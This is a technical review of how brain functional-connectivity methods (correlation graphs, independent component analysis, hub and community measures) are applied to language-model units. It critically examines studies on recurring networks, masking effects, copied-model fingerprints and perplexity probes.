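# Functional connectivity analysis of language models: communities, hubs and claims of brain-like organization

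## How brain connectivity analysis is carried over to language models

In neuroscience, functional connectivity is the statistical dependence, usually correlation, between the activity of two parts of a brain. Researchers record many brain regions at once and work out which of them rise and fall in activity together. They then treat the correlations as a network and study which regions form close-knit groups, which regions link those groups, and how far the network departs from a random one. Since 2024, several teams have applied the same procedure to large language models, using the model's internal units in place of brain regions.

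The teams disagree about what the analogy with the brain means. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, found recurring groups of co-active units and inferred that language models "may share fundamental organizational principles with biological brains". Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, used related tools on a different kind of unit and treated the analogy as purely methodological, making no biological claim. Whether a correlation network can show that a model combines information from its different parts depends a good deal on what the nodes and links stand for.

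### From blood oxygen to a graph

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the firing of nerve cells indirectly, by recording blood oxygen. When cells in a patch of cortex become active, the body sends that patch more oxygenated blood than the cells use, and the surplus slightly strengthens the magnetic signal. This is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance...* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical change of 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline, with a peak four to six seconds after the neural event. A scanner usually images the whole brain every two to three seconds, in cubes (voxels) about three millimeters wide, so a resting scan of five to ten minutes yields 100 to 300 readings per voxel.

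Even the direction of a change in the BOLD signal can be misleading. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured both BOLD and oxygen consumption in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels whose BOLD signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction.

Researchers average the voxels within each brain region to get one series of readings per region, then compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of series. The coefficient runs from −1 (one region rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 to +1 (the two move in step). For n regions, the coefficients form an n-by-n table called the connectivity matrix. Researchers use Pearson's coefficient mostly by convention. Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in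 the brain*, assembled 239 pairwise statistics that could fill the same table. The method's founding result was that the left and right motor cortices fluctuated together in people lying still in the scanner.

Almost every pair of regions has some correlation, so the raw matrix describes a network in which nearly every region is linked to every other. Researchers therefore apply a threshold, keeping only the links above a chosen strength or the strongest few percent. With 200 regions there are 19,900 pairs, and keeping the strongest 10% leaves 1,990. The standard guide to these methods is *Complex network measures of brain connectivity* (2010), by Rubinov and Sporns. They warn that researchers often set the threshold arbitrarily, and they recommend repeating the analysis over a broad range of thresholds.

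Two regions linked in such a graph can correlate strongly without nerve fibers running directly between them, because a third region drives both or because one influences the other through intermediate regions. Structural connectivity refers to the wiring itself, meaning how strongly one unit could influence another. Neuroscientists measure it from anatomy.

The interest in network shape comes from an old puzzle about how the brain can be specialized and unified at once. Segregation is the ability to do specialized work within densely linked groups of regions, and integration is the ability to combine the results rapidly across the brain. Neuroscientists look for communities, groups of nodes with denser links inside than outside, as a mark of segregation. They also look for hubs, nodes with unusually many or strong links, partly because some hubs bridge communities and so might combine their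 results. Some suspect that a "connective core" of such hubs lets the brain act as a whole. In the macaque, communities in the anatomical network match groups of visual and somatomotor areas that physiologists had already identified by other means, which is a large part of why neuroscientists take communities seriously.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often use because it is small and well studied, has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers.

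A layer has two kinds of machinery. Attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small, carry information to the current token from earlier ones. The MLP block, also called the feed-forward block, works on each token separately. It expands the list, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the result back:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the incoming list, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is the nonlinear function. Both kinds of block add their output to the residual stream, which supplies the input to everything later in the model.

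### Putting units in the place of regions

Applying connectivity analysis to a language model requires nodes, a signal for each node, a set of moments at which to read the signal, and a rule for links. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, adapt the brain method most literally. Their nodes are the numbers in one layer's hidden state, the list of values that the layer passes on. They feed the model a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and record each number's value at every token, so tokens take the place of scan times. Then they correlate every pair of series. This gives one graph per text and layer. They collected about 10,000 graphs for each model, and in some analyses kept as few as 1% of the links.

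Li and colleagues aim for something like a resting-state scan, with one graph for the whole model built from a large and varied body of text. For GPT-2 Small they used 100,000 tokens and took the model's 144 attention heads as nodes. Each head outputs a vector at each token, and they keep only its length (the square root of the sum of squares). This measures the size of a head's contribution but loses its content, much as averaging over a brain region loses the pattern inside it. The residual stream and the weights through which one head's output can affect a later head play the role of the white-matter fibers.

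Liu, Gao and colleagues record the output of every MLP block and apply independent component analysis instead of building a pairwise graph. This method splits mixed signals into components that are as statistically independent as possible. They justify carrying it over from brain data by noting that both kinds of data reflect activity and vary over time in response to input. Share prices also have these properties. The resemblance is enough to make the computation possible, but it gives no reason to expect brain-like results.

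In some respects, a language model is better suited to this analysis than a brain. Its activations can be recorded exactly and repeatably, whereas a brain scan infers neural activity from blood flow and is disturbed by breathing and head movement. A model can also provide 100,000 readings, several hundred times as many as a resting scan. Studies that build a graph from one short text give up much of this advantage. A layer of 768 coordinates has 294,528 pairs. Even if no pair were truly related and the tokens were independent, a text of 256 tokens would give about 2,900 pairs a correlation beyond ±0.16 by chance. Neighboring tokens are not independent, which makes chance correlations larger.

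The sequence of tokens is also only loosely a time series, and the tokens are better thought of as samples of the conditions in which a unit is more or less active. A Pearson correlation ignores order, so shuffling the tokens after recording, in the same way for every unit, leaves the matrix unchanged. The same is true of the standard fMRI matrix, but fMRI readings come from a single process unfolding in a brain. A transformer can compute all the tokens of a given text in parallel, and one token's computation affects a later one only through attention.

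Neuroscientists rely on correlation in part because they can't see the full wiring of a living human brain or watch its cells at work. Someone studying a language model can read every weight, record every activation, and switch off any unit to see what the model can no longer do (ablation). Correlation is therefore one option among several, and the argument for it is that it needs no task. Researchers can compute a correlation graph over the whole population of units before choosing a behavior to study, whereas methods that trace the mechanism behind a particular behavior need that behavior to start from. Correlation has a familiar drawback, the common-input confound, in which two heads that take their input from the same residual stream can correlate without affecting each other.

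In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) applied the same approach to small image classifiers, correlating their hidden neurons over images instead of tokens. By comparing the graphs across all thresholds at once, they could largely sort the classifiers by training method.

### What counts as a neuron

Papers in this field use the word "neuron" for different things. In the stricter sense, an MLP neuron is a hidden unit in the feed-forward block, measured just after the nonlinearity σ. Zheng and colleagues use the word for a coordinate of the hidden state, and Liu, Gao and colleagues use it for a coordinate of MLP(x), the block's output after W₂ has mixed all the hidden units. Other studies analyze units that are not called neurons.

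| Unit | What it is | Number in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | A hidden unit inside the feed-forward block, after the nonlinearity | 3,072 per layer |
| Hidden-state coordinate (layer output) | One number in the residual stream as it leaves a layer | 768 per layer |
| Hidden-state coordinate (MLP block output) | One number in what the MLP block adds to the residual stream | 768 per layer |
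| Attention head | A component that moves information between tokens | 12 per layer |
| Weight module | A block of weights, such as one layer's output matrix, that a study counts as a single node | Depends on how the study divides the model |
| Sparse feature | A unit of an auxiliary network (a sparse autoencoder or transcoder), active on few tokens and often interpretable | As many as the researchers choose |

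A finding about one kind of unit does not carry over to another. With hidden-state coordinates, the correlation graph and its hubs also depend on a choice of axes that the model's behavior does not fix. One can rotate the residual stream, adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and (after a minor rewriting of the normalization steps) have a model that computes exactly the same outputs but has a different correlation graph. For any given layer and body of text, rotating onto the principal axes of the activity even brings every correlation between coordinates to zero, which leaves the graph with no edges. Trained models do tend to favor some axes, since the usual training algorithms adjust each weight separately, so a hub among the coordinates may still be meaningful.

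MLP neurons are better justified as units of analysis, because the activation function σ acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden activations would change what the model computes. The architecture defines attention heads just as clearly. Neither an MLP neuron nor an attention head is much like a brain region, which contains many cells and has a physical location.

Studies also differ in how they treat negative correlations. Songdechakraiwut and Wu take absolute values, so two perfectly negatively correlated units have the strongest possible link. Li and colleagues set negative values to zero before looking for communities, so the same pair would have no link.

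### Measuring the graph

A small network with six nodes and seven links illustrates the measures. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and the seventh link joins node 3 to node 4.

A node's degree is the number of its links. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3, and the others have degree 2. When links have strengths, researchers add up the strengths instead.

The clustering coefficient of a node is the fraction of pairs of its neighbors that are linked to each other. Node 1 has two neighbors, 2 and 3, which are linked, so its coefficient is 1. Nodes 2, 5 and 6 also have a coefficient of 1. Node 3 has three neighbors, which form three pairs, and only nodes 1 and 2 are linked, so its coefficient is 1/3. Node 4 has the same coefficient. The mean over the graph is (4 + 2/3) / 6 = 0.778.

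Modularity, written Q, scores a division of the graph into communities. For each community it takes the share of all links that fall inside and subtracts the share one would expect if links attached at random while every node kept its degree:

Q = Σ [ L_c / m − (d_c / 2m)² ]

The sum is over communities, where m is the total number of links, L_c is the number of links inside community c, and d_c is the total degree of its nodes. If each triangle is a community, L_c is 3, m is 7 and d_c is 7, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.357. Putting all six nodes into one community gives exactly 0. Dividing them into the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 gives 0.08.

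Large graphs have too many possible divisions to try them all, so researchers use a search procedure. The most common is the Louvain algorithm, which Vincent Blondel and three colleagues published in 2008. Every node starts as its own community. The algorithm goes through the nodes one by one and moves each into the neighboring community that raises Q most. In the example, once nodes 1 and 2 are together, node 3 would raise Q by 0.163 by joining them and by only 0.051 by joining node 4. When no single move raises Q, the algorithm collapses each community into one node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

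Louvain can return a community in which some members have no path to others within the community. The Leiden algorithm, which Vincent Traag, Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck published in 2019, adds a step that splits such communities before collapsing them into single nodes, and it guarantees that every community it returns is connected. Both algorithms can give different results on different runs.

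Many versions of both also multiply the subtracted term by a resolution parameter γ, and a larger γ produces more and smaller communities. Li and colleagues try 16 values from 0.5 to 2.0 and keep the partition with the largest Q(γ). As written, this rule favors the smallest γ, and therefore few, large communities, because a smaller γ subtracts less from any partition's score. The number of communities in such a study therefore depends on the choice of γ as well as on the model.

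The participation coefficient measures how evenly a node spreads its links over communities. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, where each share is the fraction of the node's links that go to one community. Node 3 has two links into its own triangle and one outside it, so it scores 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.444. Node 4 scores the same, and the other four nodes score 0. *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* describes a convention in which a hub scoring up to 0.30 is provincial, meaning that it links mostly within its own community, and one scoring between 0.30 and 0.75 is a connector hub. The maximum possible score depends on the number of communities. It is 0.5 with two communities, and a node can score above 0.75 only if there are at least five. Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation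 coefficient*, note that the score also varies with the size and density of a node's own community, which can produce odd rankings among highly connected nodes.

Integration usually enters through path length, the number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. The average over all 15 pairs in the example is 1.8. A small-world network combines much higher clustering than a random network with paths about as short, and the small-world index compresses this into one number:

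σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

Here σ is the index, not the nonlinear function in the MLP block, C is the mean clustering and L is the average path length. A network can score well above 1, which supposedly indicates a small world, even when it is poorly integrated. For example, a network with ten times the clustering of a random one and paths three times as long scores 3.3. Rubinov and Sporns therefore warn against using the index in place of separate measurements. They also caution that a path in a functional network is a chain of correlations, and that nothing necessarily travels along it.

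The index already contains a null model, which is a randomized version of the network or the data that shows what would appear without the structure being tested. The usual method for graphs swaps the ends of links but keeps every node's degree the same. In the example, replacing the links 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6 removes both triangles, lowers clustering from 0.778 to 0, and shortens the average path from 1.8 to 1.67. The best division of the rewired graph still has a Q of 0.12 even though no communities were built into it, so a positive Q alone is very weak evidence of community structure.

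This method can mislead when applied to correlation graphs, because correlations tend to form triangles whatever the signals are. If A correlates with B at 0.8 and B with C at 0.8, then A and C must correlate at 0.28 or more. Degree-preserving swaps destroy that tendency, so the original network looks highly clustered next to its randomized copies. *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters of Structural Correlation Networks* compares these swaps with random networks derived from matched covariance matrices, which keep the tendency and are therefore a fairer baseline for clustering.

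Another approach is to randomize the recordings. Li and colleagues scramble the timing of each head's signal while preserving its rhythm, which removes any alignment between heads. Connectivity above this baseline rules out chance alignment, but a shared input could produce it as easily as a genuine interaction. Their comparison with a GPT-2 Small with random weights is more demanding, because the untrained copy has the same heads, shared residual stream and text, and lacks only the effects of training.

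## Functional networks found by independent component analysis

In an early attempt to scan a language model, *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) borrowed the block design of the first fMRI experiments, in which a task switches on and off while researchers look for brain areas whose signal follows it. They used Galactica-125M, a small Meta model trained on scientific text. Each scan alternated eleven prompts on miscellaneous topics with ten on a single topic, such as paleontology or pathology. For every token the model generated, they recorded 259,744 internal values. They then tested whether each value differed between the "on" and "off" blocks, without computing correlations between units.

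The researchers ran the series five times, with new prompts each time. A topic's network consisted of the values active in at least three of the first four runs. In the fifth run, the best-matching network correctly identified all five topics. Random strings of words, a useful control, produced no consistent network. But the design picks out units that respond to a topic, and two units can both respond to paleontology without interacting.

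In *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the transcript of a spoken story through BERT (an early Google language model) and three generations of Meta's Llama, and reduced each model's activity to 64 patterns over time. They used these patterns to predict the fMRI signals of 59 people listening to the same story in a single session, and mapped the brain areas that each pattern helped to predict. Many of the maps overlapped with known brain networks, such as the language network, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the models "exhibit brain-like functional architecture".

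The maps mainly show how the listeners' brains are organized. Activity in the language network tracks a story in anyone who understands it, so any signal that also tracks the story, perhaps even the rate of speech, could produce a clear map. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with an untrained model. They also argued that newer models are better organized, partly because the correlations within a group of Llama 3 patterns with similar brain maps were more uniform than those within the equivalent BERT group (a standard deviation of 0.02 against 0.21). However, the Llama 3 group had only three patterns, so its standard deviation came from just three correlations.

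### Splitting activity into sources

Several of the same researchers then left out the brain data and looked for networks inside the models alone. In their 2025 study, Liu and colleagues start from the equation

X = AS

X holds the recordings, with one row per unit and one column per token. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that a smaller number of hidden sources, the rows of S, produced them. The mixing matrix A gives the strength of each source in each unit. For example, when several people talk at once in a room with several microphones, each microphone picks up a different mixture of the voices, and ICA tries to recover the voices from the mixtures alone.

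It can do this because a sum of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do. The algorithm therefore searches for combinations of the recordings that look as unlike a bell curve as possible. FastICA, the version that Liu and colleagues used, first subtracts each unit's mean and "whitens" the data, replacing the recordings with uncorrelated combinations of equal variance, written z. It then starts from an arbitrary list of weights w and repeats the update

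w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

Here E is an average over tokens, g is a fixed curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, and g′ is its slope. After each update the algorithm rescales w to length 1, and it stops when w no longer changes. The combination wᵀz is then one source. To find several sources, the algorithm keeps their weight lists at right angles to one another.

The strengths of one source across all units form its spatial pattern, which is analogous to a brain map. With units as the rows of X, this pattern is a column of A. Liu and colleagues call it a row, which is equivalent to transposing the table. For GPT-2, a pattern is a list of 9,216 numbers, one for each of the 768 MLP output coordinates in each of the 12 layers. Liu and colleagues use a threshold to remove the small values and call the remaining units a functional network. In one set of ten, the networks had between 15 and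 72 units.

ICA returns as many components as researchers request, even if the data don't contain that many distinct networks, so a null model is important. Li and colleagues compared their attention-head correlations with scrambled recordings, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for their networks. Their evidence that the networks are real is that the same ones recur and that removing them impairs the model.

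### How often the networks recur

To measure recurrence, Liu and colleagues ran ICA on 100 texts from each of four collections (news stories, Wikipedia articles, math problems and computer code) to obtain ten template networks. They then split the activity for each of another 100 texts into ten networks and counted how many resembled a template.

Liu and colleagues measured the resemblance between two networks by dividing the number of units in both by the number in at least one. They counted anything above 0.2 as a match. Two networks of 30 units each reach 0.2 if they share ten, so most of the units in a "recurring" network can be different. They chose the cutoff from experience with brain maps and because networks above it "appear reasonably similar on subjective visual inspection".

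The table adds up their counts over the ten templates. One hundred texts with ten networks each make at most 1,000 networks per entry.

| Model | News | Wikipedia | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Matches are common in GPT-2. Two random sets of 30 units out of 9,216 would share about 0.1 units on average, so chance can't explain the overlap if every unit is equally likely to enter a network. But the networks are less distinct than their name suggests. The code texts produced more matches than networks, so some networks must have matched several templates. One template had 208 matches in the Wikipedia texts, so some texts must have contained more than one version of it.

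Networks recur unevenly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Of the 40 combinations of template and collection, 23 had no matches, while a few had between 50 and 73. ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three models, had 19 matches among up to 4,000 networks.

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to recover the networks. If so, using more components and longer texts should restore the matches. They split the models' activity into as many as 512 networks for a different experiment but did not report how often those networks recurred.

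*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, offers some indirect evidence. It used ICA to decide which MLP neurons to keep when shrinking a model, and tested different numbers of components on Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 22.3 with 10 components, 18.9 with 128, 18.5 with 256 and 20.2 with 512. Ten components do seem too few for a model of this size. The researchers suspected that the algorithm had failed to converge at 512, so a finer split is not automatically more faithful. These results don't measure whether networks recur, and the three models in the original study differ in training data and design as well as size. The claim that networks recur has almost no support for ChatGLM3.

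### Switching the networks off

Liu and colleagues then masked the networks by setting their units to zero. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for each of eight tasks and compared its performance when intact, with a random 15% of units masked, and with all ten networks masked. The ten networks together contain less than 2% of units. The table shows results for five of the tasks. Scores are accuracy, except for question answering, where they measure word overlap with the correct answer.

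| Task | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |

On sentiment, where guessing scores about 0.5, the model lost nearly everything. On paraphrases it lost much less.

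On AG News, masking a single network of 36 units cut accuracy from 0.861 to 0.575, and masking all ten networks cut it only slightly further, to 0.556. Masking any one of three other networks also lowered accuracy substantially, while masking any one of the remaining six had very little effect. Masking the largest network, which has 72 units, left accuracy at 0.847. Of two networks with 15 units each, masking one reduced accuracy to 0.675 and masking the other reduced it only to 0.848.

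The ten networks also overlap heavily. Their sizes add up to 366, but 2% of GPT-2's units is 184, so each unit in them belongs to about two networks or more on average. Much of the effect of the four damaging networks may therefore come from a few units they share. Masking only the shared units, and then only the rest, would test this.

For Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, Liu and colleagues used prompts instead of fine-tuning. With its ten networks masked, Qwen scored zero on five of seven tasks and below 0.02 on the other two. ChatGLM3 did about as badly, with a best score of 0.14. Random guessing would score far above zero on a multiple-choice task, so these results show that the model stopped giving usable answers, but not that it lost a particular skill. ChatGLM3's attempts to summarize a news article with one network masked at a time support this. Two of the ten masks left a mostly readable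 summary, while others produced an endless repetition of numbers, a fragment of a sentence, or nothing. A random 15% mask left the summary intact, but the tables for these two larger models have no random control.

In the reverse experiment, they kept the units in the networks and masked everything else. They increased the number of networks from 10 to 512 and concluded that about 10% of units are enough for acceptable performance. This holds for GPT-2 on AG News, where 830 units (9%) gave an accuracy of 0.846 and 1,606 units restored the intact model's accuracy. Other tasks needed more. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, GPT-2 needed 2,109 units (23%) to match its intact score. Qwen needed about 14% of its units to recover on AG News.

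Some of the recoveries also mean little. Both larger models scored 0.691 on CoLA with 64 or more networks kept, the same score a model would get by labeling every sentence grammatical.

The 10% figure also doesn't count the attention heads or the MLP neurons. All the attention heads stayed active, and so did the MLP neurons, because each output coordinate depends on every hidden neuron in its block. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether the same number of units chosen by a simpler method would have done as well.

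### Large units or cooperating units

The random control shows that the networks contain unusually important units. It can't show that the units are important because they work together, since they may also be unusually large or variable. The method itself favors variable units. FastICA's sources are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the variance of unit i is

Var(xᵢ) = Aᵢ₁² + Aᵢ₂² + … + Aᵢₖ² + remainder

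where k is the number of components and the remainder is whatever they fail to capture. No unit's weight in a network can therefore exceed its own standard deviation. Suppose one unit has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with a source. Its weight is 0.95. A second unit with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of only 0.3 has a weight of 3, and a cutoff on weight will choose it first. Liu and colleagues describe centering the recordings but not rescaling each unit, which would remove this advantage. They also found that most network units lie in the deeper layers and inferred that functional connectivity is stronger there. Deeper layers often write larger numbers into the residual stream, which could produce the same result.

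Units with extreme activity can be vital to a model, and finding them doesn't require network analysis. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier coordinates in BERT made language modeling much worse, while disabling as many random ones had almost no effect. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports the same contrast in the last layer of newer models. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* used only a ranking by activity to find a very small set of neurons in many open models that stay highly active across tasks and whose removal makes the model collapse.

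A random mask of 1,382 units in GPT-2 has only a 15% chance of including any given vital unit. If ten units were each vital on their own, the mask would include at least one of them 80% of the time and usually do visible damage. The small effect of the random mask therefore suggests either that GPT-2 has very few vital units or that it fails only when it loses several together. The second possibility would be consistent with units working together. A better control would mask units from outside the networks, matched to the network units in layer, average size and variance.

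The pruning study by Liu and colleagues comes closer to such a test. This time they rescaled each neuron's activity before running ICA and compared their choice of neurons with that of FLAP, a method from *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023). FLAP scores each unit separately, regardless of which units are active together, by multiplying its variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights.

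With 20% of Vicuna-7B removed, perplexity was 16.4 with ICA and 16.7 with FLAP, compared with 11.3 for the intact model. At 30%, FLAP had the lower perplexity, 24.8 against 26.0. On Llama 2, ICA's perplexity was lower by 0.3 at 20% and by 0.5 at 30%. These figures leave out a correction that FLAP normally applies after pruning. When both methods used the correction, FLAP did better on both models at 30%. The two methods may not choose the same neurons, but searching for groups of neurons had little advantage over assessing them one by one.

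### A fingerprint for copied models

The same team has also used the networks to try to detect copied models. Some developers alter an open model and present it as their own. In *FNF* (short for "functional network fingerprint"), Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) compare network activity in the suspect model and the original.

They give both models the same ten Wikipedia texts and record the hidden-state coordinates output by one transformer layer. They use CanICA, a version of ICA, to split each model's activity into 64 networks whose maps over units are as independent as possible, whereas the 2025 study looked for independent signals over tokens. For each network, they average the activity of its units at every token. They then compare every network in one model with every network in the other using Spearman's rank correlation, average the correlations over the texts, and take the highest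 of the 4,096 as the score.

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| A model and its fine-tuned relatives | 0.60–0.96 |
| A model before and after losing half its parameters | 0.50–0.97 |
| A merged model and the three models that went into it | 0.84–0.96 |
| A model before and after reordering or rescaling of its units | 0.98–1.00 |
| Mistral-7B and two enlarged models built from its weights | 0.57–0.80 |
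| Different sizes or generations in the Qwen and ChatGLM2/3 families | 0.46–0.58 |
| Models that developers trained independently | 0.17–0.38 |

The fingerprint still matched after further training on 700 billion tokens, with a score of 0.83. It also separated some models that an existing method, REEF, could not. REEF scored the unrelated models ChatGLM2 and Llama 3 at 0.91 out of 1, while the fingerprint scored them at 0.32.

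Liu and colleagues report no error rate, and the highest score for an unrelated pair is the maximum of only seven such pairs. The gap between 0.38 and 0.46 is narrow, and the right cutoff depends on the settings. With 10 networks instead of 64, the score for ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 fell from 0.58 to 0.32. Very short texts also weakened the fingerprint.

Reordering a model's coordinates is an easy test for the method, which averages over a set of units and ignores their positions. Rotating the residual stream, which mixes the coordinates, would be a harder test, but Liu and colleagues did not try it. Their formula also assumes that both models split a text into the same tokens. Unrelated models often don't, and poor alignment would lower their scores regardless of their networks. This can't explain every low score, because Amber, an independently trained model with the same design and tokenizer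 as Llama 2, reached only 0.30.

### Recurrence and resemblance to the brain

Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the recurring networks to the brain's default mode network, a group of regions that is typically more active when people rest or let their minds wander. Neuroscientists find this network in roughly the same places in different people. Finding similar networks in GPT-2 across many texts is more like scanning the same person many times. It shows that some units keep varying together as the text changes. We would expect this from fixed weights and a few highly variable units even if the model had no brain-like organization.

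In their fingerprint study, Liu and colleagues found that independently trained models have little in common, and they liken different model families to distinct "neural species". When they applied Llama 2's 64 networks to the same coordinates in Amber and in OpenLLaMA, another separately trained model with the same design, the average correlation was about zero. This was expected, because the numbering of the coordinates is arbitrary. But even the best match among all 4,096 pairs of networks was weak, and in Amber's case the two networks had no coordinate in common. If every language model had its own version of the default mode network, this search should have found it, at least if the network was visible in the layer they examined.

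Networks from two models can also match when the input is meaningless. For Llama 2 and Llemma, a math model descended from it, the matching score was 0.87 on Wikipedia text and 0.74 on random tokens. Some of the shared activity may therefore depend on simple properties of the input, such as which token is present or its position.

In the January 2026 revision of their original study, Liu and colleagues report that amplifying the units in some networks can improve performance, either overall or on specific tasks. An improvement limited to one task would be better evidence of a functional network than recurrence or a general collapse, if amplifying equally active units outside the network did not have the same effect.

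## Hub neurons in correlation graphs of hidden states

Zheng and colleagues test whether the correlations between "neurons" in one layer, meaning hidden-state coordinates, are related to how well the model predicts the text. They use the whole table of correlations, whereas independent component analysis sorts a model's units into groups. They also identify the hubs in this table and switch them off. They posted the study in June 2025 and revised it in January 2026, and the two versions report partly different experiments.

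### Predicting perplexity from correlations

Each text yields one correlation matrix and one perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where t is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Zheng and colleagues dropped the 1% of texts with the highest perplexity and the 1% with the lowest. They then trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from a network's internal activity, on 80% of the remaining texts and tested it on the other 20%.

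In the revised version, a probe that uses the correlation matrix explains about 91% of the variation in perplexity among the test texts (R² of about 0.91). A probe that uses the activations reaches an R² of about 0.42. When the graph keeps only its strongest 1% of links, the probe's R² is still above 0.6. The first version covers 13 models from the GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. Among the six largest, which have up to 14 billion parameters, R² ranged from 0.71 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.92 for Pythia-6.9B.

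The comparison between 0.91 and 0.42 is lopsided. In a layer of 768 coordinates, the activation probe receives 768 numbers and the graph probe has 294,528 correlations to draw on. Memorization can't explain the gap, because both scores come from texts that the probes had not seen. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain it either. Zheng and colleagues also used a graph neural network, which gives each coordinate a short list of learned numbers, Φ, and mixes the lists according to the correlation matrix A:

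Φ′ = ReLU(A Φ Θ)

Here Θ is a small table of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The probe then predicts the perplexity from the average and maximum over all coordinates. It uses far fewer weights than a probe with one weight per pair, yet it reached 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.89 for both Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The graph probe's advantage more likely comes from using a richer summary of the activity. One number per coordinate can't describe how that coordinate varies over several hundred tokens, while correlations describe some of that variation. But Zheng and colleagues compute the correlations from the activations, so the graph contains no information that the full activations lack. A fairer comparison would use another summary of the same size, such as the correlations between arbitrary mixtures of coordinates. If that predicted perplexity equally well, perplexity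 would be related to the model's activity in general and not to this particular network.

High accuracy can also come from features of the text that have little to do with the question. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 language models to identify words and their grammatical forms. As a control, they trained identical probes on labels they assigned to words at random. Nonlinear probes identified words slightly more accurately than linear ones, but their advantage was even larger on the random labels, so part of it came from memorization. An equivalent check for perplexity would be to have the graph probe predict a property of the text that doesn't depend on the model's skill, such as the text's length.

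### Length, repetition and rare words

Text length may plausibly affect both the graph and the perplexity. The texts contain between 256 and 1,024 tokens, with an average of 676 for GPT-2. A longer text gives the model more context for the later tokens, which usually lowers perplexity. Length also affects the correlation matrix. If two coordinates are unrelated and the tokens are independent, their correlation in a text of t tokens typically differs from zero by about 1/√t, which is 0.06 for the shortest texts and 0.03 for the longest.

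Repetition could have a similar effect. Legal boilerplate or a list of similar entries is easy to predict, and it also repeatedly puts the model into nearly the same state, which alters the correlations. Rare words are hard to predict, and they also affect the hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) closely relates a token's frequency in the training data to the size of certain unusually large coordinates. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) attributes such coordinates to frequency in its title.

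Some evidence suggests that text length alone does not explain these results. For GPT-2, Zheng and colleagues found no clear relationship between perplexity and the total strength of a graph's links, although a strong effect of length should have produced one. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models*, a follow-up study with some of the same authors, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) controlled for length directly, but on a different task. They used the same kind of graph to detect hallucinated answers from models that take both images and text. The graph probes were right 79 to 91% of the time, compared with 50 to 64% for a probe given only the length of the text and about 65% for one given its average word meaning. Zheng and colleagues restrict the range of lengths but report no such baseline for perplexity.

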